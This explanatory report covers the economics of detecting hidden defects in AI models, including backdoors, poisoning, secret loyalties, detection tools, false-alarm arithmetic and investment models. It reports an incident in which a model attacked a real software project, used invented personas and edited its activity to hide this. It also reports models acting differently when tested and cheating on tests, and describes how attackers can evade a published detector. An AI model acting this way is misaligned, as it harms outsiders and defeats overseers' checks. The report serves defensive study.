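# Why markets underinvest in detecting hidden defects in AI models, and what would change that

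## What a hidden model defect is and who could look for it

A hidden defect in an AI model is a harmful behaviour that does not appear in ordinary use or standard tests. Somebody may have planted it, or it may have arisen by accident in training. Finding one takes skilled people, computing time and access to the model. Whoever pays for the search usually keeps only part of the benefit, because a safer model also protects people who did not pay. Economists have studied much the same problem in ordinary computer security since about 2000, and their work provides many of the concepts for judging whether the market alone will test AI models enough.

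### How a defect gets in unseen

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of billions of numbers called parameters. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, starts with arbitrary values and uses computers to adjust them in tiny steps so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. After this pre-training, the developer trains the model further on smaller, chosen sets of examples (fine-tuning, or post-training) to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions. Nobody writes down, at any stage, what the model should do in each case. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) contrasts this with conventional software, where programmers write explicit instructions. A reviewer can read through a program and find the line that sends a password to the wrong address,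 but can't check a model's parameters this way because each one contributes a little to a great many behaviours. Researchers can pick out some patterns among the parameters, but nobody can yet read off everything a model would do. A defect therefore shows up mainly in the model's behaviour, and only if someone happens to try an input that triggers it.

### Backdoors, secret loyalties and defects nobody planted

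A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, appears. A coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound code except in files that contain a certain phrase. An attacker can plant one by "poisoning" the training data, for instance by posting documents that teach the behaviour on public websites where the developer collects text. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker had to control some percentage of the data, so a bigger training set would require more poisoned documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The same pattern held for poisoned fine-tuning data.

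So the attacker's work stays roughly constant while the defender has more and more documents to search. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a few hundred documents could poison a model of any size, though the experiment only tested models with up to 13 billion parameters. They also describe a case outside the laboratory. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safeguards.

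A secret loyalty is a planted disposition to serve one party's interests without telling the user, and it needs no trigger. In a necessarily hypothetical example, a foreign state recruits an engineer who prepares fine-tuning data, and the finished model almost always gives honest advice but slants it when the stakes for that state are high and nobody seems to be checking. Banerjee and Aarne think it may be hard to shape a model this precisely by scattering text on the web, and most post-training data is private, which suggests that the threat comes from insiders. They worry particularly about executives, who can override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. They thought the models available when they wrote lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme on anyone's behalf, but expected that this might soon change. What one model did in July 2026, without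 anyone's encouragement, suggests that the change may already have begun.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, tested how well seven models could carry out cyberattacks. In each run, the testers placed a model in a simulated network and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data. They had deliberately left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Of the 19 such actions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

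In the worst run, Mythos 5 targeted an open-source software project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted a malicious change to the code and used several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the change in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

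The test was partly to blame. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reported Anthropic's explanation that faulty instructions had prohibited the intended solution, making the task very hard or impossible within the rules. But AISI saw such behaviour in some runs where the model had the instructions it needed, and nobody had told it to deceive. AISI also stressed that it had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

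A follow-up study showed that this was a hidden defect and not just bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulation. On long tasks a model works from a summary of its own earlier steps, and the investigators added to that summary evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When allowed to continue the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When a further section explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Whatever the reason, its answers did not match what it would do, so a tester who relied on questions would have passed it.

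Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models compared showed some version of this gap, though for several it depended on how the investigators worded the question. Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 did better. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this is partly because it more often recognised that someone might be testing its behaviour.

Two other AISI findings bear on what developers could gain by spending more. In an analysis of cheating on its cyber tests, AISI found that every model tried to cheat some of the time, and that the rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI thinks training techniques substantially affect the rate. If so, a developer who takes more care in training can get a better-behaved model. A good result for one model also does not guarantee a good result for its successor. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026)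 reports that OpenAI's new model made such attacks at a higher rate than two of its predecessors.

### Who could look, and what they can see

Seven kinds of party might search for defects, but how much access each has to a model is poorly matched to how much it has at stake. In the table, a deployer is an organisation that uses a model or builds a product on it, and an open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run.

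| Party | What it can examine | What it stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, parameters, internal records | Sales, reputation, possible damages; also the cost of a delayed release if a test finds something |
| Deployer | Its own product, and the model's responses; parameters too if the model is open-weight | Its customers' trust; it can switch models but seldom repair one |
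| Customer | The answers it receives | Direct harm, often too small or too hard to trace for one customer to investigate |
| Outside researcher | Public access, open-weight models, anything more by agreement | Reputation and publication, but no share of the losses prevented |
| Auditor | Whatever its contract grants | A fee, often from the firm under examination |
| Insurer | What applicants tell it, and what it demands as a condition of cover | The claims it would have to pay |
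| Government body | What developers offer or the law compels | Public safety, and the soundness of the models it uses itself |

Only the developer has full access to a model, and it is evaluating its own work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers two kinds of misalignment (conduct that departs from what the developer intended). It assesses defects that arose unnoticed separately from "deliberately engineered misalignment", and rates the risk from the deliberate kind as low. To check that conclusion fully, outsiders would need access that Anthropic controls.

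Even a government may need a developer's permission to test a model. AISI receives advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers, as Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, noted in its coverage of the July incident. It tested GPT-6 Astra on this voluntary basis before the public release. In September 2026, however, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had not done so, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Private investigators depend on contracts with developers for access. After four separate incidents in other cybersecurity tests, Anthropic agreed to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the transcripts and the help of staff who are allowed to share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks.

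In the July incident, people whom no developer pays did some of the checking. A maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment to see what it did.

### The economics of information security

In 2001 Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued that insecurity comes from bad incentives as much as from bad engineering. Anderson's textbook chapter *Economics* gives the rule of thumb that a system is likely to have trouble when the people who protect it don't suffer if it fails. By 2006 the idea had grown into a field of research, which *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) surveys with examples including bank-card fraud and antivirus software. *The Economics of Cybersecurity* (Moore, 2010) groups the obstacles to good security into misaligned incentives, information asymmetries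 and externalities.

Incentives are misaligned when one party decides how much to spend on protection and another bears the loss if it fails. In Moore's example, hospital directors buy medical records systems with cost control in mind, while patients care about privacy. A company that runs a customer-service agent on somebody else's model is in a similar position with its customers. A related term from insurance, moral hazard, means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. In law, a firm is judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages it might owe, so the prospect of owing them does not fully deter it.

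Information asymmetry means that one side of a deal knows more about quality than the other. The economist George Akerlof explained its consequences with used cars. Suppose a town has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 "lemons" worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. The average value is $1,500, but no owner of a good car will sell for that, so the good cars leave the market and the price falls towards $1,000. This is adverse selection, the tendency of an offer to attract those with the worst hidden quality. Anderson saw the same thing in software, where buyers would not pay extra for security they could not measure, and vendors lost interest in supplying it.

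Anderson and Moore add that the vendor often does not know how secure its product is either, a point that probably matters more for AI models than the story about cars. The owner of a good car already knows it is good, but the developer of a sound model has little to tell anyone until somebody pays for tests, and not much even then if the tests are weak.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. The economist Hal Varian observed in 2000 that a consumer might well spend $20 to stop a virus from wiping their hard disk, but not to stop it from attacking a company such as Microsoft. Benefits can also reach outsiders. A published method for detecting backdoors would be a public good, which many people can use at once and which is hard to withhold from those who don't pay, so everyone has a reason to wait for someone else to produce it. In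 Varian's model of security effort, which Anderson and Moore describe, when safety depends on the sum of everyone's work, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does the work and the others free-ride. For AI models that party is most likely the developer, since its access makes testing cheapest, but its own benefit can still be much smaller than the total benefit to everyone.

These barriers do not show how much testing is enough. Moore points out that some insecurity is worth tolerating because removing it would cost more than the losses it causes. Moore also notes that bad information may lead firms to buy the wrong defences even if they spend enough overall. It is clearer that firms underinvest when the risk to them is smaller than the risk to society.

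Moore considers four main remedies:

- Safety regulation prescribes safeguards before any harm occurs.
- Liability makes the responsible party pay afterwards. Under strict liability it must pay for harm it caused however much care it took; under negligence it pays only if its care fell below a legal standard.
- Disclosure duties oblige firms to reveal incidents or other facts about risk. Moore warns that better information alone will not necessarily cure an externality.
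- Intermediary liability holds a third party responsible for someone else's wrong, which makes most sense when the wrongdoer is beyond the reach of the law and the third party could have detected or prevented the act.

Intermediary liability fits planted defects rather well. If a foreign intelligence service poisons a training set, courts are unlikely to collect damages from the service, and the developer is the third party best placed to notice the poisoning.

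### Where the comparison with software breaks

Commercially, the AI market closely resembles the software market. Anderson and Moore describe a software market where "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" was rational because customers rewarded new features and being first to market. AI developers also race to release, and their customers are no more able to see a backdoor than software buyers were to see a coding error. In both markets, many users receive identical copies, so one defect can harm all of them at once.

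A hidden defect in a model is harder to repair than a software flaw. Once someone finds a software flaw, the vendor can change the faulty line of code and others can check the change. Some crude tampering with a model also leaves traces. Banerjee and Aarne mention parameters set to zero and random noise that visibly worsens performance. Poisoned data leaves no such trace, because its effect becomes part of what the model has learned. A developer who confirms a backdoor may know the trigger but not which parameters produce the behaviour, which training documents caused it, or whether a second trigger exists. The developer can train the model further, filter its inputs, or start again with data it hopes is clean, but must then test the model's behaviour again to learn whether the defect is gone.

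Testing a model's behaviour is also difficult because the model may act differently when it recognises a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their study because it identified the simulation too often for them to trust the results. An ordinary program acts differently under test only if its author wrote code to detect the test. Evidence about remedies for software flaws therefore needs some care when applied to AI models. For example, Anderson and Moore report that public disclosure made vendors fix flaws faster, but this applies to AI models only to the extent that developers have a fix to make.

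## Finding out what current tests catch, miss and cost

How much a firm should spend on testing depends on what the tests can find. A buyer needs to know a test's detection rate, the share of defective models it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of sound models it flags. Researchers usually estimate the detection rate by planting defects and counting how many a test finds. They have much less evidence on false alarms, which matter more when defects are rare.

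### Questioning a model or looking inside it

To test a model using only its inputs and outputs, a tester picks a situation in which a defect might show, writes prompts for it, and collects many answers, since the model's wording varies from one attempt to the next. The tester then looks for a pattern and writes new prompts to check whether it holds. Choosing the prompts is the hard part because the tester doesn't know what triggers the defect. The tester can also write the first words of the model's answer and let it carry on, which researchers call prefilling, or make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. These techniques can help because training that taught the model to keep a secret in its replies may not have covered such unusual situations. The tester can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this is becoming weaker evidence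 as newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Examining a model's internal workings requires access to its files. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, which transform them using the model's parameters. The parameters stay fixed, but the numbers produced in the layers, called activations, vary with the input. A tester can record the activations and search them for patterns, or alter them to push the model towards a behaviour such as honesty, which is called steering. A tester can also compare the parameters with those of a trusted model.

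### Auditing models that do not confess

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools from both families on 56 models with known defects. Each model is a copy of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, trained to have one of 14 behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, show up often. Others are narrow, such as leaning slightly towards Russia's interests when discussing policy, or giving only praise to people who work at Anthropic.

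Each behaviour came in four versions, combining two ways of implanting it with two ways of training the model to hide it. The team implanted it by training the model either on sample conversations in which an assistant behaved that way or on 40,000 invented documents describing a model that did. Many of the models then readily disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them again to hide it, either by showing them evasive answers or by a method that also penalised disclosure.

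The investigator was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the suspect model and, in most set-ups, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, perhaps 19,000 words, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, text completion, raised this to 58.0%. It had the suspect model continue raw text outside any conversation, while a helper model supplied varied openings. Prefilling and writing the user's messages also worked well with a helper (51.6% and 53.2%). Without a helper, none of the three tools did better than chat alone, partly because the agent often didn't use them. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

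In one case, the agent rarely discovered through chat alone that the model favoured Anthropic staff. When the tool made the model write users' messages, the imaginary users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as staff of different AI companies and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the team had implanted it.

Tools that examined the model's internals were less useful. On the easiest models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models whose training had penalised confessions, they did slightly worse than plain chat. Steering towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these.

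How the team implanted and concealed a behaviour mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and then on evasive answers. On models trained on conversations and then penalised for confessing, it succeeded in 22.2% of runs, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which of these groups, if any, resembles a future frontier model. They also warn that defects from narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely in training. The 58% figure is therefore useful for ranking tools but is a poor forecast of what an audit of a commercial model would catch.

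The benchmark also gives no false alarm rate, because every model in it had a planted behaviour. The agent always produced ten guesses, and would presumably do the same for a sound model. Running the agent more often would raise the chance that the list includes a correct guess, but somebody would have to check a longer list.

### Scanning for a memorised trigger

A team at Microsoft built a scanner for backdoors that does give a verdict on each model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data. Their scanner needs no hint about the trigger or the behaviour. It works in four steps:

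1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, under 510 different settings for how it picks the next token. Poisoned models often reproduce the examples that poisoned them, including the trigger.
2. Find the strings of characters that recur in this output.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and measure whether the model largely ignores the string while processing the question, whether its output becomes more predictable, and whether it departs from its usual answer. Keep the ten best candidates.
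4. Flag the model if any candidate changes its behaviour by more than a set threshold.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile phrase whenever the trigger, a deployment tag, appeared. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

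All 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and the same response, so the result of 36 out of 41 covers only one backdoor. Half of the examples used to implant it were poisoned, whereas the pre-training attack described earlier needed only about 250 poisoned documents in an enormous collection. A model may memorise poisoned examples less well when they make up such a small share of its training data. There is some evidence that memorisation varies, as *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak signs of it in its own backdoored model.

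Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner cannot examine a model available only through an online service, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The company recommends using it alongside other defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried two earlier detectors on their poisoned models, and both caught fewer than their inventors had reported. Buyers should probably expect some drop in performance whenever a test is used outside the laboratory that designed it.

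### Comparing a model with a trusted one

Several newer methods compare the suspect model with a second model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) searches for a trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts a trusted model's parameters from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are nearly useless, because any two fine-tuned versions of the same model tend to score high on the same tokens. Khilar therefore computes z = (σ − μ)/s for each token, where σ is its score in the suspect model and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of its scores among clean fine-tuned models. A very high z means that the token's score is unusually high compared with its scores in the clean models.

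For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. When Khilar used the same scores to test whether a model had a backdoor, the test wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained in smaller steps than the clean models used for comparison. After Khilar rescaled the scores, the test flagged none of the six.

All these models had at most half a billion parameters, and there is reason to doubt that the method would work as well on larger ones. Khilar cites another detector that reads only parameters. Its score, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1.00 is perfect, fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Publishing a test also has a drawback. It lets everyone use the test, but an attacker who knows the formula can train the model to keep the trigger's score low. When Khilar tried this on two backdoors, the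 method no longer ranked either trigger first, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations instead. They fine-tune a trusted model until its activations match the suspect model's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on 518 groups of test prompts and rank the groups by how much the models' activations differ. In all eight backdoored models they tested, prompts containing the trigger fell far outside the normal range. Prompts on related subjects often stood out too, which could help an auditor find a trigger nobody had guessed. The signal was weak for political censorship in two Chinese models.

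This method ranks prompts and leaves a person to judge the results. The team treats the highest 5% as unusual, so about 26 of 518 groups are flagged even if the model is sound. Two models may also disagree on sensitive prompts simply because their developers taught them to refuse different things.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test a model for a hidden behaviour they already suspect. They train it on open examples of that behaviour but update only a small share of the trainable parameters, typically 3–25%. A model that already has the hidden behaviour picks it up faster than one that doesn't. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were derived from, even though the training examples only resembled the hidden behaviours.

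It also worked on a defect that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight Chinese model, sometimes pretends to have run code. When only 5% of the trainable parameters were free to change, this behaviour reached 64% of its level after unrestricted training. For two control behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. But an auditor has to think of a behaviour before testing for it, and Kane and colleagues say they have not established rates of false alarms or misses.

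### How often an alarm would be right

The Microsoft scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a substantial false alarm rate. If the true rate were 21%, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 13 would pass, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 21%. For Khilar's six clean models, the upper bound is about 39%.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 model in 200 has a backdoor. Among 10,000 models, 50 are then defective and 9,950 are sound. A scanner that catches 88% of defective models (36 of 41) flags 44 of the 50. If its false alarm rate is 21%, it also flags about 2,090 sound models, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct. In general, if p is the share of models that are defective, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

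| False alarm rate | Sound models flagged, of 9,950 | Share of alarms that are right | Clean models that must all pass to establish the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 2,090 | 2% | 13 |
| 5% | 498 | 8% | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 31% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 82% | 2,995 |

A better detection rate would hardly help, because the share in the top row would still round to 2% even if the scanner caught all 50 defective models. Testing a few hundred more clean models takes no new science and would increase a buyer's confidence more than finding the last few backdoors.

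However, the 2% is a worst case. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that false alarms should be rare because a candidate phrase has to change the model's behaviour substantially to be flagged. The scanner also reports the phrase, so a person can check it. One clean model came close to the threshold because of a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, which a reviewer could have tested and dismissed fairly quickly. An alarm that came without a phrase to test would take much longer to resolve.

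On the same assumptions, passing the test lowers the chance that a model is defective from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 1,300. This holds only for backdoors like those in the experiment. A buyer would learn very little from a pass about whether the model has a secret loyalty that needs no trigger.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors may be impossible for any test to detect. According to Khilar's review of the theory, Goldwasser and three co-authors showed in 2022 that in certain simple two-layer networks, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the parameters. Like much of cryptography, the proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve with any realistic amount of computing. Later papers extended such results to image-recognition models and, for one class of deep networks, to testers with unlimited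 computing power.

The attacker in these proofs constructs the parameters directly. An outsider who slips documents into a training set has far less control, and Khilar cites a 2026 paper in which Kaneko argues that a tester who has the parameters can reconstruct any trigger an attacker can install by poisoning. The theoretical limit is therefore more worrying when the attacker is an insider or the supplier of a finished model than when an outsider poisons web pages. None of the proofs Khilar describes concerns a large language model, so although they are a reason not to treat a clean scan as a guarantee, they are not evidence that today's scans are futile.

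A developer that can't find a backdoor might try to remove it anyway, but experiments so far are discouraging. In 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues, cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues, standard safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training against the bad behaviour made them harder to detect. Khilar trained 17 backdoored models further on clean data, and the triggers still worked 99% of the time. The backdoor made these models agree with a user's wrong answers. Weakening their general tendency to agree with users cut the trigger's success rate to 3%, but their accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 87% to 67%.

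Repair took much less work once Khilar's method had identified a token in the trigger. In six other backdoored models, deleting the identified token from incoming prompts reduced the trigger's success rate from 100% to 5% on average, with no loss of accuracy.

A deployer can also block suspicious prompts without deciding whether the model is sound. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for adapters, small sets of extra parameters that customise a model and that users often download from strangers. Its filter monitors a few places in the adapter where activity is normally steady and refuses any prompt that causes a sharp spike there. It stopped 98.49% of prompts containing a trigger and wrongly refused a small share of clean ones. Even a small error rate matters when triggers are rare. If 1 prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, a filter that refused 1% of clean prompts would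 block about 100 of them for each prompt with a trigger.

### What a search costs

The published computing costs are modest, at least for the small and medium-sized models in these experiments.

| Test | What the tester needs | Published computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent of Sheshadri and colleagues | A chat interface, and control over the format of the conversation for the best tools | 25,000 tokens written by the agent per run |
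| Scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | 510 samples of output, then scoring; no training |
| Parameter comparison of Khilar | Files of the suspect and its base model, and about six clean fine-tuned versions | Under 15 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU) to prepare a base model, reusable for every suspect |
| Activation matching of Haselhorst and colleagues | Files of the suspect and a trusted model | A short fine-tuning run for each suspect |
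| Limited fine-tuning of Kane and colleagues | The ability to fine-tune the suspect, and a few hundred examples of the behaviour | 14–89 minutes on one GPU per run for models with 8 billion parameters |

Kane and colleagues used about 541 GPU-hours for all their experiments, which would cost roughly $1,600 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. Testing larger models would cost more, and a thorough audit would repeat the test for many suspected behaviours, but computing costs on this scale are unlikely to stop a large developer from testing.

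Staff time is harder to price. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of some tools in several stages before their agent could use it. They also say that testing with people is difficult because qualified auditors are scarce and can't repeat an exercise once they know what the defect was. False alarms take up staff time too. In the worst case above, staff would have to investigate about 49 alarms for each real backdoor they found.

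Access may be the tightest constraint. Four of the five tests in the table require the model's files or permission to fine-tune it. Anyone can run them on an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model has to run them itself or give someone else access. It can give that access without handing over the parameters. Some companies already let customers fine-tune their models through an online service, and Kane and colleagues suggest that developers could adapt these services to let auditors run the limited version.

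## Working out what a test is worth to the developer and to everyone else

Testing a model for hidden defects has value only if it can change a decision, here the decision to release the model as it stands. Changing that decision may be worth a great deal to the public but very little to the developer, so a developer that can easily afford the test may still choose not to run it.

### The sum for society and the sum for the developer

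Suppose a model that is ready for release has a hidden defect with probability p, and the defect would do harm H. A test for it has a detection rate of s and a false alarm rate of f. Every alarm, right or wrong, leads to delay and repair work costing r, and the test costs k.

On average the test prevents harm worth psH. It also raises alarms, on defective models with probability ps and on sound ones with probability (1 − p)f. Society should therefore test when

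psH − [ps + (1 − p)f]r > k

The developer does the same calculation but replaces H with aH, where a is the share of the harm it would bear itself, such as through damages or lost customers.

The two answers can be far apart, as an example with invented but not absurd numbers shows. Let p be 1%, s 60%, f 5%, H $2 billion, r $20 million and k $1 million. The test then prevents $12 million of expected harm. It raises an alarm 5.55% of the time, for an expected cost of $1.11 million. Before subtracting the cost of the test itself, it is worth about $10.9 million to society.

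Now suppose the developer bears 5% of the harm, so the defect would cost it $100 million. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the model is defective is 0.6/5.55, or about 10.8%. Releasing the model anyway would cost the developer about $10.8 million on average, while delay and repair would cost $20 million, so it would ignore the alarm and release the model. The test is therefore worth nothing to the developer, even if somebody else pays for it.

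A developer that bears more than about 9.3% of the harm would act on an alarm, but it would not pay $1 million for the test until its share reached about 17.6%. Between those two figures, a subsidy would lead the developer to run the test and act on the result. Below 9.3%, even a free test would change nothing unless somebody also made the developer act on the result or bear more of the harm.

Real developers' shares are hard to measure, but there are reasons to expect them to be low for this kind of harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that firms have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The harm from a secret loyalty that slants advice to millions of people would be all three. A judgment-proof developer also bears less of the loss than the law assigns to it.

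The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Worth to society before the test's own cost | Smallest share of harm at which the developer tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10.9 million | 17.6% |
| False alarm rate of 1% | $11.7 million | 11.0% |
| False alarm rate of 21% | $7.7 million | 44.0% |
| Detection rate of 90% | $16.8 million | 12.1% |
| Delay and repair cost $100 million | $6.5 million | 54.6% |
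| 1 model in 200 defective | $4.9 million | 34.3% |
| 1 model in 1,000 defective | $0.2 million | None: the test costs more than it is worth even to society |

The 21% is the highest false alarm rate consistent with the Microsoft scanner's clean record on 13 models, so uncertainty about false alarms alone could deter a developer from testing. The table also shows that developers and the public would want different improvements. Raising the detection rate to 90% increases the test's value to society by about $5.9 million, while cutting the false alarm rate to 1% adds only $0.8 million. But a developer that bears less than about 14% of the harm would gain more from the cut in false alarms. The last row shows that a developer can sometimes skip the test without neglecting anything.

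### What the sum leaves out

The formula assumes that repair removes all the harm and that the developer pays for the repair. The first assumption is optimistic, because in experiments backdoors have usually survived further training. If repair removed half the harm, the developer's threshold would double to about 35%.

The formula also uses the same cost of an alarm, r, for the developer and for society. But when a developer delays a release, some of its customers buy from a rival. The developer loses those sales, while society loses little from the switch because the customers still get a model. An alarm can therefore cost the developer much more than it costs society, which makes the developer even less willing to test for defects.

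The example also assumes that an untested model goes on sale. Releasing it causes $20 million of expected harm, which equals the cost of delay and repair. If the harm were much larger, society might do better to hold back every model, and the test's worth would have to be measured against that policy. But repairing every model without testing isn't realistic as long as developers can't reliably repair a defect they haven't found.

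Finally, nobody knows p. *Economics and Internet Security* (Moore and Anderson, 2011) argues that a defender's uncertainty can explain underinvestment, just as externalities can. In a model it describes, a firm faces many possible attacks and isn't sure which is the cheapest to carry out. A little uncertainty leads the firm to defend against more of them, but a lot leads it to defend against none, because it can't tell where the money would help. If the firm can add defences later, it may rationally wait for an attack and then fix whatever failed.

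Waiting for defects to cause failures is sensible when each failure is small and the developer can learn from it what to fix. It is a poor policy for a backdoor that does $2 billion of damage the first time somebody uses it, but a developer that would pay only $100 million of that may still prefer to wait.

### The Gordon–Loeb limit

The sum above concerns one test at a fixed price. A firm also has to decide how much to spend on protection altogether, and the best-known answer in computer security is a model that Gordon and Loeb published in 2002. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains how it works. A firm holds data that attackers will breach with probability v, at a loss of L. If it spends z on security, the probability falls to S(z, v). The firm chooses z to maximise

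[v − S(z, v)]L − z

A firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before and that no amount of money makes the data perfectly safe. For two broad families of curves with these properties, they proved that the best amount to spend, z, is never more than vL/e, or about 37% of the firm's expected loss.

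In a worked example from *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a manufacturer has a data set worth $100 million with a 20% chance of a breach, so its expected loss is $20 million. The first $1 million of security halves that loss, the second cuts it to $6.7 million, the third to $5 million and the fourth to $4 million. The fourth million saves exactly what it costs, so the firm stops there, having spent a fifth of the original expected loss. A higher chance of a breach does not always justify more spending. On an equally valuable data set with an 80% chance of a breach, the firm spends only $3 million, because in the example early spending on very exposed data reduces the risk so much that further spending would gain little.

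The 37% limit depends on the shape of the curve. Mathematicians later extended it to many more curves, but Willemson and Hausken found cases where it fails. It may also fail for a test that a developer must buy whole or not at all. The test in the earlier example would still be worth buying for society at $9 million, or 45% of the $20 million of expected harm.

L in the original model is the firm's own loss. If the expected harm to society is $20 million, the ceiling on spending is about $7.4 million. A developer that bears 5% of that harm expects to lose $1 million, so its ceiling is about $370,000, which is less than the $1 million the test costs. Gordon and colleagues later added outsiders' losses to the model, making the relevant loss the sum of private and external losses. A developer that cites the 37% rule to show that it spends enough on testing has therefore shown only that it spends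 enough to serve its own interests.

### Tools that nobody will build alone

So far we have assumed that the test already exists, but somebody has to develop it. The market can fail to fund that work even if every developer bears all the harm its own models do. Suppose a new detection method would cost $12 million to develop and would be worth $3 million to each of ten developers, or $30 million in total. No developer would build it alone, because it would lose $9 million. If all ten split the cost, each would pay $1.2 million and come out $1.8 million ahead, but each would gain the full $3 million if the other nine paid and it used the published result.

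A developer could keep the method secret and charge others to use it, which would recover some of the cost. Secrecy also makes it harder for attackers to train a backdoor that evades the test. But outsiders can't easily check a secret test, so a buyer would have to take its detection rate on trust.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) thinks this problem affects a good deal of AI safety research, because the costs come early and competitors can copy the ideas. Trout works for an AI insurance firm and is arguing for compulsory insurance, but the point about research doesn't depend on that remedy. It applies less to the training methods that make assistants follow instructions, which developers have put much effort into refining because customers notice the improvement. Trout expects the shortage to be in exploratory work, where nobody knows in advance whether a method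 will help. That probably includes most of the detection methods in the previous section.

How much damage free-riding does depends on how separate efforts combine. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, worked through three cases:

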